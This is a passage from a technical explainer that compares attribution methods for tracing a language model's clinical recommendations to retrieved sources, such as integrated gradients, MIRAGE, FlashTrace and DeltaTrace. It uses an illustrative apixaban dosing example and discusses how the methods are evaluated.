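Yan and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives on 256 text-only cases: citing the source sentences most similar in meaning to the summary sentence, and prompting the model to cite its own sources. In the results below, F1 combines the share of citations that were correct with the share of correct sources that the method found. Exact match is the percentage of summary sentences for which the whole set of citations was correct.

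| Method | Qwen2.5-VL F1 | Qwen2.5-VL exact match | LLaVA-NeXT F1 | LLaVA-NeXT exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 76.3 | 58.7 | 62.3 | 23.3 |
| Similarity of meaning | 72.1 | 41.7 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| Model's own citations | 40.1 | 27.8 | 42.6 | 23.5 |

Attention beat the alternatives on Qwen2.5-VL, but on LLaVA-NeXT similarity had a slightly higher F1 and the model's own citations did as well as attention on exact matches. These results only partly support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that attention is consistently better. Performance also depends heavily on how the software combines the attention weights. When it used only the source token with the highest weight, instead of a vote among the top few, F1 on Qwen2.5-VL fell from about 76 to about 12.

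Another language model determined the correct citations by judging which source sentences supported each summary sentence. The test therefore measures corroboration. The similarity method came close without using anything from inside the summarising model.

A revised version of the system, ClinTrace, also gives each summary sentence a groundedness score so that software can flag or withhold sentences with low scores. In one example, the first sentence of a summary accurately described the patient's weight gain and infertility and scored 0.027. The last sentence linked the infertility to polycystic ovary syndrome, which nobody in the conversation had mentioned, and scored 0.016. Flagging that last sentence could keep a clinician from ordering hormone tests based on an invented explanation.

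The scores are less clear in other examples. A radiology report described fluid around both lungs, decreasing on the right and unchanged on the left. The summary merged these findings into "stable or decreased", which scored 0.022, the same as an accurate sentence about the heart. The bare heading "IMPRESSION:" scored 0.035. Yan and colleagues also note that attention spreads more thinly as the output gets longer, so later sentences tend to score lower. Invented explanations often come at the end of a summary too, and four examples aren't enough to tell whether their low scores reflect invention or position.

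### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output would change if an input changed slightly. The input has to be numerical for this, so the software works with each token's embedding, the vector that represents it when it enters the model. If F is the log-probability of the target and eᵢ is the embedding of token i, gradient times input gives the token this score:

score(i) = eᵢ · ∂F/∂eᵢ

The dot product adds up the contributions of all the numbers in the embedding. One forward pass computes the answer's probability, and one backward pass computes the gradients for every token. The score estimates how much the answer's log-probability would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the change is linear.

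Language models are far from linear, and repeated evidence shows the problem. Imagine dials A and B that fade the two guideline passages in from 0 to 1, with case C always present. A simple formula that roughly reproduces the earlier log-probabilities for "2.5 mg" is:

F = −1.60 + 1.50 × (A + B − A × B)

F is −1.60 with neither passage and −0.10 with either or both. The gradient for A is 1.50 × (1 − B), which is zero when B is fully present. The gradient for B is likewise zero when A is fully present. With both passages present, gradient times input therefore gives each a score of 0 and misses their joint effect, as leave-one-out did.

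Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this by measuring the gradient along a path instead of at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input e′ to the real input e:

IG(i) = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂F(e′ + t(e − e′)) / ∂eᵢ] dt

If the baseline is "neither passage", both dials rise from 0 to 1 together. The gradient for each is 1.50 × (1 − t), which averages 0.75 over the path. Each passage scores 0.75, almost the same as its Shapley value. The scores add up to 1.50, the full effect of the passages, because integrated gradients always sum to the difference in output between the real input and the baseline:

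Σ IG(i) = F(e) − F(e′)

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the path. With 50 points, that takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes, which is more computation than ContextCite's few dozen runs. But the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of tokens, so scoring words takes no more passes than scoring sentences.

### How the baseline changes the highlighted words

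The sum is correct for any baseline, but the baseline determines which tokens get the credit. Suppose the dosing rule is in the context, and the model gives "2.5 mg" a log-probability of −1.60 + 1.50 × a × w. Here a is 1 if the patient meets the age criterion and 0 otherwise, and w does the same for weight. For the 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg, both are 1. Three baselines give three different explanations of the same recommendation:

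| Patient in the baseline | Score for age | Score for weight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years old, 71 kg | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 82 years old, 71 kg | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 50 years old, 58 kg | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |

A display based on the second row would highlight only "58 kg", while one based on the third would highlight only "82 years old". Neither display would be wrong. The second row shows why this patient's dose differs from that of a heavier patient of the same age, a comparison that is helpful when case C is in the context. Gradient times input would give both criteria 1.50, so the contributions would add up to 3.00 even though the effect is 1.50.

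Integrated gradients always gives a score of exactly zero to a token that is the same in the baseline and the real input, however important the token is. Developers often use a neutral baseline instead, such as vectors of zeros or a repeated padding token. But a language model's output for such an input may mean very little, and the points along the path from the baseline to the real input are vectors that don't correspond to any words. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also point out that integrated gradients can understate a token's influence where the output changes sharply. A clinical display that uses the method should at least show the clinician what the baseline was.

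The scores also depend on the attribution method. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared integrated gradients with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, on a classifier of medical text. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.37.

Foppen et al. tested token-level attribution on 20 breast cancer cases from a public dataset, using Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods. They applied it to Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. They call the method "perturbation-based integrated gradients" and report that the highest-scoring tokens matched the clinical factors they expected. The study shows that a hospital could compute such scores on its own hardware, without sending patient data to a cloud service.

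Foppen et al. scored the patients' clinical features, not retrieved evidence. In the dosing example, this would mean scoring "82 years old" and "58 kg" in the clinician's question, but not the rule in passage A or the record in case C. Software could score both kinds of text in the same run, and a clinician would need both to see whether the model had applied the rule to the right facts. Foppen et al. conclude that their results validate the traceability that regulators require. That conclusion is too strong for 20 cases, especially as a sensible-looking heat map is weak evidence that the scores are faithful. They do acknowledge that the scores are statistical associations and that connecting them to causal clinical reasoning needs more research.

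### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, starts at the output and works back to the input. It takes the score of the target and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It then repeats this for every layer until it reaches the tokens. In its simplest form the rule is:

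R(i) = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ] × R(j)

R(j) is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 2, they receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. Each step divides the relevance without adding or removing any, so the token scores should add up to the target's score.

Attention makes this harder because each weight depends on all the others and the rule has no exact way to divide the credit. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method, LTP, that handles attention with an approximation and needs one forward and one backward pass. Because of the approximation, the scores no longer add up exactly. On a measure of this error, where zero means a perfect sum, LTP scored 0.73 and gradient times input scored 1.01.

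To test the scores, Jantsch and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the right answer. They then did the reverse, keeping only those tokens. If the scores are good, the probability should be low in the first case and high in the second, so the results below give the difference between the two. All are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

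| Method | Factual sentences (Known 1000) | Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Averaged attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Averaged attention did better than integrated gradients on all three datasets. It nearly matched LTP on questions about a passage, which is the task of the three most like RAG. Recommending a dose based on one sentence of a guideline resembles that task. In the film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, only LTP did much better than random. A recommendation that depends on details scattered through a long patient history might be more like the film reviews.

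LTP explains a token's logit, the raw score that the model gives the token before converting the scores for all tokens into probabilities. This limitation could matter for dosing, because a token can also become more probable when a competitor's logit falls. If a passage warns against 5 mg, it may make "2.5" more likely mainly by lowering the logit of "5", and LTP would miss that effect. One remedy is to explain the difference between the two logits.

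### Adding curvature

HETA adds a measure of curvature to cover cases where the gradient is close to zero but a larger change to the input would still affect the output. Its score for token i has three parts:

score(i) = M(i) × [β × S(i) + γ × I(i)]

M(i) traces attention through the layers to the target, using both the attention weights and the size of the value vectors. The M(i) values sum to 1 across all tokens, and a token with no route to the target gets zero. S(i) measures curvature using the second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding (the Hessian in the method's name). I(i) measures how far the model's next-token probabilities shift when the software masks token i. Pramanik and colleagues weight S(i) and I(i) equally, setting both β and γ to 0.5.

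The masking term is a deletion test, so HETA combines internal measurements with the approach they were meant to replace. The curvature term uses only the second derivatives within a single token's embedding, so it doesn't directly measure the combined effect of two tokens. This matters in the example because the dose depends on age and weight together.

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on 2,000 paragraphs that each joined a piece of a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. A good method should give high scores to the evidence in the science passage and low scores to the story. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, HETA scored 5.10 and the next best method scored 3.78. Integrated gradients and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, both scored below zero. The measure is the difference between two shares of a total of 1, so it should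 never exceed 1, and these figures must be on some other scale. The ranking is therefore more informative than the size of the gaps. The language models GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the evidence for the test.

Integrated gradients looks useless in these results, but in Jantsch and colleagues' test it did well on questions about a passage. The teams used different tasks and measures, and each found its own method best.

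HETA is slower than simpler methods, takes more memory and is less efficient on long texts. Its default approximation processes the text in overlapping windows of 512 tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the team measured curvature only in the last six layers. HETA's scores also can't be negative, so if case C lowered the probability of "2.5", HETA might highlight it as strongly as passage A. A clinician could then mistake evidence against the dose for evidence in favour.

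### Tracing answer tokens to retrieved documents

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method designed for RAG. MIRAGE first identifies which tokens of the answer depend on the retrieved text, then traces only those tokens back to particular documents. This avoids many meaningless highlights, because a clinician doesn't need a source for "the" or "patient".

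For each token of the finished answer, the software computes the model's probabilities for every possible next token twice, with the retrieved documents and without them. The earlier words of the answer stay the same. The difference between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σᵥ P(v | with documents) × ln [P(v | with documents) / P(v | without documents)]

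The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose that, at the start of the dose, the model gives "2" a probability of 0.90 with the documents and 0.40 without them. It gives "5" probabilities of 0.08 and 0.55, and all other tokens together 0.02 and 0.05. The divergence is then about 0.56 nats. It would be close to zero for "mg", which is nearly certain with or without the documents. The version of MIRAGE that needs no human labels treats a token as context-sensitive if its divergence is at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer.

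MIRAGE removes all the documents together, which avoids the problem that repeated evidence causes for leave-one-out. But its threshold is relative, so it could still mark a few words as context-sensitive because they changed more than the rest, even if the model would have given the same dose without the documents and only the phrasing changed. Those highlights would be accurate for the phrasing, but a clinician might conclude from them that the dose came from the documents.

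To trace "2" to its sources, MIRAGE finds the token the model would have written without the documents, here "5". It computes the gradient of the difference between the probabilities of "2" and "5" with respect to each context token, and uses the length of that gradient as the score. It keeps the highest-scoring tokens, for example the top 5%, and cites the documents they come from. The comparison with "5" suits a dosing decision because the clinician wants to know why the system chose one dose over the other. But the score has no sign, so Case C could score highly because it pulled the model towards 5 mg, and MIRAGE would then cite it as a source for 2.5 mg.

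Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with human judgements of whether each document supported the answer to a short factual question. On 1,144 examples in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with the human labels 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% after the team set its threshold using 142 labelled examples. A separate 11-billion-parameter model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, agreed 84.2% of the time when the examples were machine-translated into English and 68.0% when they were not.

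For longer answers, the team compared MIRAGE with the model's own citations, scoring both with the 11-billion-parameter model. With the small open model Zephyr, MIRAGE's F1 was 45.6, against 30.6 for the model's own citations. With Llama 2, the scores were much closer (27.6 against 26.0), and a smaller share of MIRAGE's citations were correct (26% against 38%).

Both tests score citations by whether the cited text supports the answer, while MIRAGE looks for text that influenced the answer, so some of its apparent errors may be correct. In one example, the model wrote that entering a code on a keypad could prevent false alarms, but the retrieved document said the code would stop a siren that had already gone off. The model's own citation and the judge both linked the answer to this similarly worded document, while MIRAGE cited nothing. A model could similarly confuse a guideline's dose for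 stopping a condition with one for preventing it, and a missing citation would be a useful warning.

MIRAGE also needs fairly little compute. It takes two forward runs for the answer and one backward pass for each context-sensitive token, although backward passes take a lot of compute with large models and long contexts. Qi and colleagues did not test it on clinical text or on language models above 7 billion parameters. As with deletion scores, an earlier phrase such as "the reduced dose" can keep "2.5" probable without the documents, and MIRAGE would then mark "reduced" as context-sensitive instead of "2.5". Tracing a dose is even harder when the model writes several paragraphs of reasoning before it.

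## From scores for single words to an explanation of a whole recommendation

A developer has to decide which words of a recommendation the software should explain. If the system writes "The recommended dose is 2.5 mg twice daily", the software could explain the whole sentence, "2.5 mg" alone, or the choice of "2.5 mg" over "5 mg". All three are reasonable but can produce different highlights. This decision is harder when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the dose then depends mostly on the reasoning it has already written.

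### Choosing the target

Suppose the context contains passages A and B, case C, and an instruction to answer in one sentence with a dose in milligrams. Each invented score below is the fall in nats when the software deletes the text in that row. The software deletes passages A and B together because they repeat each other.

| Deleted text | P("2.5 mg") | P("5 mg") | Score: whole sentence | Score: "2.5 mg" alone | Score: "2.5 mg" against "5 mg" |
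|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.08 | – | – | – |
| Instruction | 0.45 | 0.04 | 6.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Passages A and B | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 3.74 |
| Case C | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.06 | −1.45 |

The instruction has the highest score for the whole sentence because it determines the sentence's form. Case C has a positive score because it contains the words "twice daily", which make the end of the sentence more likely. Neither fact helps a clinician who wants to know why the dose is 2.5 mg.

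The last column uses a contrastive target, which is the difference between two log-probabilities:

contrast = ln P("2.5 mg" | context) − ln P("5 mg" | context)

The instruction now scores zero, because deleting it halves the probability of both doses. Case C scored close to zero when the target was "2.5 mg" alone, because deleting it can't raise a probability of 0.90 by much. It now has a clear negative score, because deleting it cuts the probability of "5 mg" to a quarter of its original value. But the model would have recommended 2.5 mg with or without case C, so a display should show the probabilities as well as the contrast.

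A contrast also deals with the tokens that the two doses share. Both contain "5" and "mg", and the log-probabilities of those tokens reveal little about the decision. Splitting the contrast into its tokens gives three parts:

[ln P("2") − ln P("5")] + [ln P("." after "2") + ln P("5" after "2.")] + [ln P("mg" after "2.5") − ln P("mg" after "5")]

The second and third parts are close to zero, because those tokens are almost certain once the model has chosen the first one. Nearly all of the contrast therefore comes from the choice between "2" and "5". For two tokens at the same position, the difference in log-probabilities equals the difference in logits, so methods that explain logits can use the same target. Scoring the complete doses is still safer, because "5" could be the start of "50 mg", and some pairs of doses, such as 10 mg and 15 mg, may have the same first token.

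*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied this idea to language models. In the paper's example, the early model GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient scores mostly highlight "from", which explains little beyond the "-ing". Contrasting "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" highlights "stop". For most of the methods tested, contrastive scores had a bigger advantage over ordinary ones when the relevant evidence was further from the target. That is encouraging for RAG, where a guideline passage may be thousands of tokens before the dose.

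Contrastive scores helped people only slightly. Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient-times-input scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the kind of case that matters most in medicine, contrastive scores raised accuracy only to 52.3%, little better than guessing.

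A contrast also needs a suitable alternative. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that small Qwen3 models made in mathematics, coding, following instructions and tasks that use tools. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would put the model back on a correct path. They found a clean pair for between 17% and 41% of the mistakes, depending on the benchmark, and concluded that the approach is informative for some failures but does not apply to all of them. Apixaban is an easier case because the label gives only two doses for this use. Even so, comparing "2.5 mg" with "do not give apixaban" instead of with the other dose would highlight different text, such as a list of drug interactions.

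Tan and colleagues' search for the first wrong token is also relevant to dosing. If the model wrongly writes "the patient meets one criterion" and then "5 mg", the first wrong token is "one", and the dose follows from it.

### How written reasoning absorbs the credit

Suppose the model writes "The patient is 82 and weighs 58 kg, which meets two criteria, so the reduced dose applies" before it recommends 2.5 mg. Deletion methods leave this text in place, so "2.5 mg" stays probable even without the guidelines. The probability might be 0.99 with passages A and B and 0.97 without them, so the two passages together would score 0.02 nats, compared with 1.50 when the model answered directly.

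The guidelines still have an influence, but mostly on the reasoning. Suppose deleting the passages makes the reasoning sentence 17 times less likely, which lowers its log-probability by 2.83 nats. Log-probabilities add, so the combined effect on the reasoning and the dose is 2.83 + 0.02 = 2.85 nats. A clinician who saw only the 0.02 for the dose could be misled, as with the faint highlights for repeated evidence.

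Methods that read the model's internal numbers have a similar problem. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, follow a chain of variable assignments through a long text. As the model wrote longer reasoning, the share of attribution that went to that reasoning rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of relevant input tokens ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% when the model answered directly to below 10% when it reasoned first. The pilot used only one example, so the figures illustrate the problem but don't establish how large it usually is.

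### Adding up paths of influence

One remedy is to score the reasoning as well as the dose, then combine the results. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, which does this with a graph. CAGE applies an existing attribution method to each sentence the model generated, scoring the influence of all the text before it, including the model's earlier sentences. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1.

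The influence along a path is the product of its links. In the dosing example, CAGE might produce these values:

| Source | Direct influence on the dose | Influence on the reasoning | Total influence on the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages A and B | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.54 |
| Patient's details in the question | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.37 |
| Case C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.09 |
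| The model's reasoning | 0.80 | – | – |

Direct attribution gives the guidelines 0.10, while the path through the reasoning raises this to 0.54. For longer reasoning, CAGE puts all the direct influences in a matrix A and calculates:

total influence = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix. The first term contains the direct links, the second contains the paths with one intermediate step, and so on. The sum ends because text can only influence what comes after it.

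Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. One test, on school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE raised this proportion in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With sentence deletion on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the proportion rose from 0.26 to 0.44. CAGE also did better in all 80 deletion tests in their main results. The first measure assumes that relevant sentences deserve equal credit, which is doubtful when one sentence gives a dosing rule and another gives a patient's weight.

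The graph has its own weaknesses. The shares always add up to 1, so CAGE would divide all the credit among the pieces of text even if the apixaban rule came from the model's training. Multiplying the links also assumes that the dose depends on the same part of the reasoning that the source influenced. If case C affected only the phrase "weighs 58 kg", and the dose depended only on "two criteria", a sentence-level graph would still connect case C to the dose.

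*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a related method, AttriCoT, which fits equations for how the log-probability of each step depends on the steps before it. Results from five datasets and four reasoning models suggest that the first and last steps have special influence and that models may refer back to the input in the middle and later stages. A path from the guideline can therefore enter the reasoning at several points.

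### Tracing a whole span in one pass

CAGE needs scores for every generated sentence, which takes a lot of computation when the reasoning is long. Pan, Liu and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, works with tokens and scores a whole span at once. In each attention head, the contribution of token j to the vector at token i is the attention weight α(i, j) times a transformed value vector vⱼ. FlashTrace measures how much smaller the target vector y would be without a contribution z:

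proximity(z, y) = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖)

Here ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values in y. If y is (3, 1) and z is (2, 0), removing z reduces the sum from 4 to 2, so the proximity is 2. If z is instead (−2, 0), removing it increases the sum from 4 to 6, and the proximity is zero.

To score a span, FlashTrace adds up the vectors of all its tokens and applies the formula to the total. This saves computation because vⱼ is the same for every target token:

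Σᵢ α(i, j) × vⱼ = vⱼ × Σᵢ α(i, j)

FlashTrace adds up the attention weights, which are single numbers, and does the computationally intensive vector calculation once for each source token. With a target of 5,000 tokens, it took less than 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method took more than 38 minutes.

It then repeats the process. The first pass explains the final answer and gives each reasoning token a score. The second explains the reasoning, with those scores as weights, so that "two criteria" can count for more than "which". If ρ₀ is the share of the first pass that went to the reasoning, the input scores are:

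final scores = first-pass scores + ρ₀ × second-pass scores

With the values in the table, ρ₀ is 0.80 and passages A and B again get 0.54. Longer reasoning may need more passes. Pan, Liu and colleagues used only one extra pass in their main experiments. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) argues that a limited number of passes still gives too little credit to the original evidence. Its method, which is for models that read images and text, adds up all the paths.

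Whether the extra pass makes the scores more faithful is less clear. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, it moved credit from the reasoning to the input, as intended. But it barely changed the scores on two deletion tests, where lower is better. One went from 0.127 to 0.128 and the other from 0.209 to 0.205. The extra pass probably affects how much credit the input gets more than which input tokens rank highest. A display that ranks only retrieved text might therefore gain little from it, while one that claims to show how much a dose recommendation relied on the guidelines would need it.

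Pan and colleagues also report that FlashTrace works best when the evidence is clear and localised. When many tokens each contribute a little, important ones can be ranked too low, and formatting or connecting words can be scored too highly. They recommend treating such results as a rough guide to where the evidence is. The method would suit a recommendation based on a dosing rule stated in one sentence of a guideline better than one based on details throughout a patient's history.

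### Dividing a measured difference

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, take a different approach. Their method runs the model twice on the same fixed response. The first run uses the original context. In the second, an end-of-sequence token, which normally marks the end of a text, replaces each token under test. The difference in the response's log-probability is the amount to explain:

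ΔF = F(original) − F(masked)

DeltaTrace works backwards through the model and divides this difference among the masked tokens. It uses the slope between the two runs instead of the gradient, which is the slope at one point. If an internal value goes from a₀ to a₁ and the next value goes from h₀ to h₁, the slope is (h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀). When the model multiplies two changing values, such as attention weights and value vectors, DeltaTrace divides their joint effect equally between them.

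This solves the earlier problem of repeated evidence, where gradient times input gave both passages zero. The formula with two dials was −1.60 + 1.50 × (A + B − A × B). Between the masked and original runs, each dial goes from 0 to 1. The product A × B also rises by 1, and DeltaTrace's rule assigns half of that rise to each dial. Each passage therefore scores 1.50 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, for a total of 1.50.

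Each step of the backward pass preserves the total, so the token scores add up to ΔF, and a developer can add the scores in a sentence or passage to get its overall score. The method takes two forward runs and one backward pass. Integrated gradients has the same property but needs a backward pass at every point on its path. A correct total doesn't guarantee that each token's share is correct, because the equal division is a convention. The scores also depend on the masked run, where the input contains a long series of end-of-sequence tokens that no clinician would enter.

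Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on 1,243 examples, using Qwen3-8B. In tasks where the model had to find facts hidden in a long text, the tenth of tokens that DeltaTrace ranked highest contained 6 to 24 percentage points more of the evidence than FlashTrace's top tenth. On HotpotQA, DeltaTrace's top sentences contained all the supporting facts for 85% of the questions, compared with 75% for FlashTrace and 88% for AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. DeltaTrace and FlashTrace took about the same time, 11.4 and 12.2 seconds. All the tasks involve artificial puzzles, encyclopaedia questions or mathematics, so the results don't show how well either method would work on clinical guidelines.

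The results also depend heavily on the details of the test. Both teams measured the percentage of relevant tokens that each method ranked in its top tenth on the same type of variable-tracking task, with these results:

| Method | Pan, Liu and colleagues' test | Liang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes (which FlashTrace extends) | 13.6 | 81.2 |
| AttnLRP | 21.2 | 83.4 |
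| FlashTrace | 69.8 | 72.4 |
| DeltaTrace | – | 93.8 |

FlashTrace's large lead in the first test disappears in the second, where Liang and colleagues scored only tokens in the body of the passage. A hospital choosing between these methods would learn more from a small test on its own guidelines than from either ranking.

When DeltaTrace explains the reasoning and the dose together, it keeps the reasoning from getting the credit. In the dosing example, it would explain the full 2.85 nats. But that target also includes the wording of the reasoning, so text that led the model to write "which meets" instead of "meeting" would get credit too. A more precise target would be the contrast between "two criteria" and "one criterion" at the point where the model stated the number. The contrast between the doses could then be a separate target, to check whether the dose follows from the reasoning.

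### What a negative score means

Negative scores are useful in medicine because they can show which evidence pushed the model towards a different dose. DeltaTrace keeps them, but CAGE and FlashTrace do not. Walker and Ewetz removed them because negative influences can cancel one another or change sign along a path, which makes the totals unstable. In the dosing example, CAGE gave case C a positive score of 0.09, which looks like weak support for 2.5 mg.

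With the contrastive target, case C scored −1.45, which means that it shifted the model towards 5 mg. The case doesn't contradict the guideline, since both doses follow from the same rule. Labelling the record "made 5 mg more likely" would be accurate, but "evidence against 2.5 mg" might lead a clinician to think that the case and the guideline conflict.

The words in case C may also have scores with opposite signs. "Received 5 mg" might score −1.90, while "71 kg" scores +0.35 because it helps the model distinguish the two patients, and the creatinine value scores +0.10, for a total of −1.45. In another record, large positive and negative scores might add up to zero, and a display that showed only the total would make an influential record look irrelevant. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) measures the strength of a segment's scores separately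 from the consistency of their direction, and a clinical display could do the same.

That work also warns against dismissing text with negative scores as unimportant, because the model may have needed to explore a wrong approach before it found the answer. For example, the model might write "a similar patient received 5 mg" and then write that the similar patient weighed more than the current one. The first statement could lower the probability of "2.5 mg" even though it led to the comparison that determined the dose.

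### Agents that search over several turns

Some systems retrieve evidence in several steps. An agent might search for the apixaban label, write a note about the dosing rule, look up the patient's weight, note that the patient meets two criteria and then recommend a dose. A single attribution pass over the conversation will probably credit the last note. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) call this provenance collapse in *Tokengeist*.

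Their method, also called Tokengeist, works backwards through the conversation. It uses an existing attribution method to score the sentences in all earlier turns, gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence and selects the top three turns. If the model wrote a selected turn, Tokengeist explains that turn in the same way. If a tool such as a search engine returned it, Tokengeist goes to the request the model sent to the tool and continues from there. It stops at user turns and system instructions, or after eight steps.

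In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution points to the previous turn, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist finds both the earlier turn in which the customer gave a health reason and the database record showing that they had insurance.

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 statements from 685 conversations, mostly about services such as travel and retail. Across four open models, the proportion of original sources found rose from 11–38% to 82–94%. For statements that depend on several sources, as a dose depends on a rule and a patient's details, a score for finding the correct links between turns rose from 23% to 52%. Other language models produced the reference answers, and humans checked a small sample. The scores therefore measure agreement with these annotations,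 not with what happened inside the model. Many of the conversations also came from a different model from the one Tokengeist used to score them.

The figure for original sources would mean less in a clinical system, because Tokengeist counts only the user's messages and the system's instructions as original sources. A retrieved guideline is a tool result, so it would count as an intermediate step, even though it is the text a clinician most needs to check. The score for finding all the relevant turns, including tool results, is more informative. On the airline and retail conversations, it rose from about 24% to about 70% for two of the models when they used averaged attention. The score for finding the right words within those turns was lower, at about 35%. Tokengeist would therefore often lead a clinician to the right document without highlighting the sentence that contains the dosing rule.

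## How attribution scores are tested, and how well they do

Researchers have no known correct attribution scores to compare against, so they test the scores indirectly. In most tests, they delete or hide text and check whether high-scoring text affects the answer more than low-scoring text does. The results need careful interpretation because a method can do well on one test and badly on another, and on one widely used test, random scores did better than several established methods.

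### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test ranks the pieces of the context by score, removes them one after another from the top, and records the probability of the original answer after each step. With a good ranking, the probability falls early. An insertion test starts with none of the pieces and adds them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the probability rise early. One common summary of a deletion test is the average fall, called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

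AOPC = (1/K) × Σₖ [P(answer | all pieces) − P(answer | top k pieces removed)]

The sum runs over the K steps of the test.

In the dosing example, leave-one-out ranks passage B just above passage A and puts case C last, with a negative score. Software that ranks texts by their similarity to the clinician's question might put case C first, then A and B, because case C describes a very similar patient. The table shows invented probabilities of "2.5 mg" as the test deletes the texts in each order.

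| Texts deleted | Leave-one-out order (B, A, C) | Similarity order (C, A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Two | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AOPC | 0.41 | 0.13 |

The deletion test correctly ranks leave-one-out above similarity. Deleting texts in order of similarity first removes the only one that supports 5 mg, so the probability of "2.5 mg" rises. An insertion test gives the same ranking, because adding B first raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.95, while adding case C first lowers it to 0.20.

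But the test uses only the order of the scores. Shapley values also rank B just ahead of A and case C last, so they get the same AOPC as leave-one-out. The test can't detect that leave-one-out gives A and B a total of only 0.05 nats.

Liang and colleagues also used a measure that takes the size of the scores into account. As the test hides more text, the measure compares the remaining share of the attribution with the remaining share of the effect on the answer. If a passage has 60% of the attribution, hiding it should remove about 60% of the effect. Their method, DeltaTrace, ranked first of seven methods on 11 of 13 tasks by this measure and on 10 of 13 by an ordinary deletion curve.

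### Predicting the effect of new deletions

A simpler measure is the top-k drop, the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the k highest-scoring pieces. In the dosing example, the top-1 drop is 0.03 nats and the top-2 drop is 1.50, because the model can use either guideline passage. A developer who measured only the top-1 drop would conclude that the method had found nothing important. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured the drop after removing one, three and five sentences when they tested ContextCite.

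They also used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests whether the scores predict the effects of deletions chosen at random. The software makes several random deletions and records the probability of the answer after each. It then adds up the attribution scores of the pieces that remained, and treats the sum as a prediction:

LDS = ρ(actual probabilities, sums of the remaining pieces' scores)

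ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the predictions rank the deletions in the order of their real effects, and about 0 if the predictions are unrelated to those effects.

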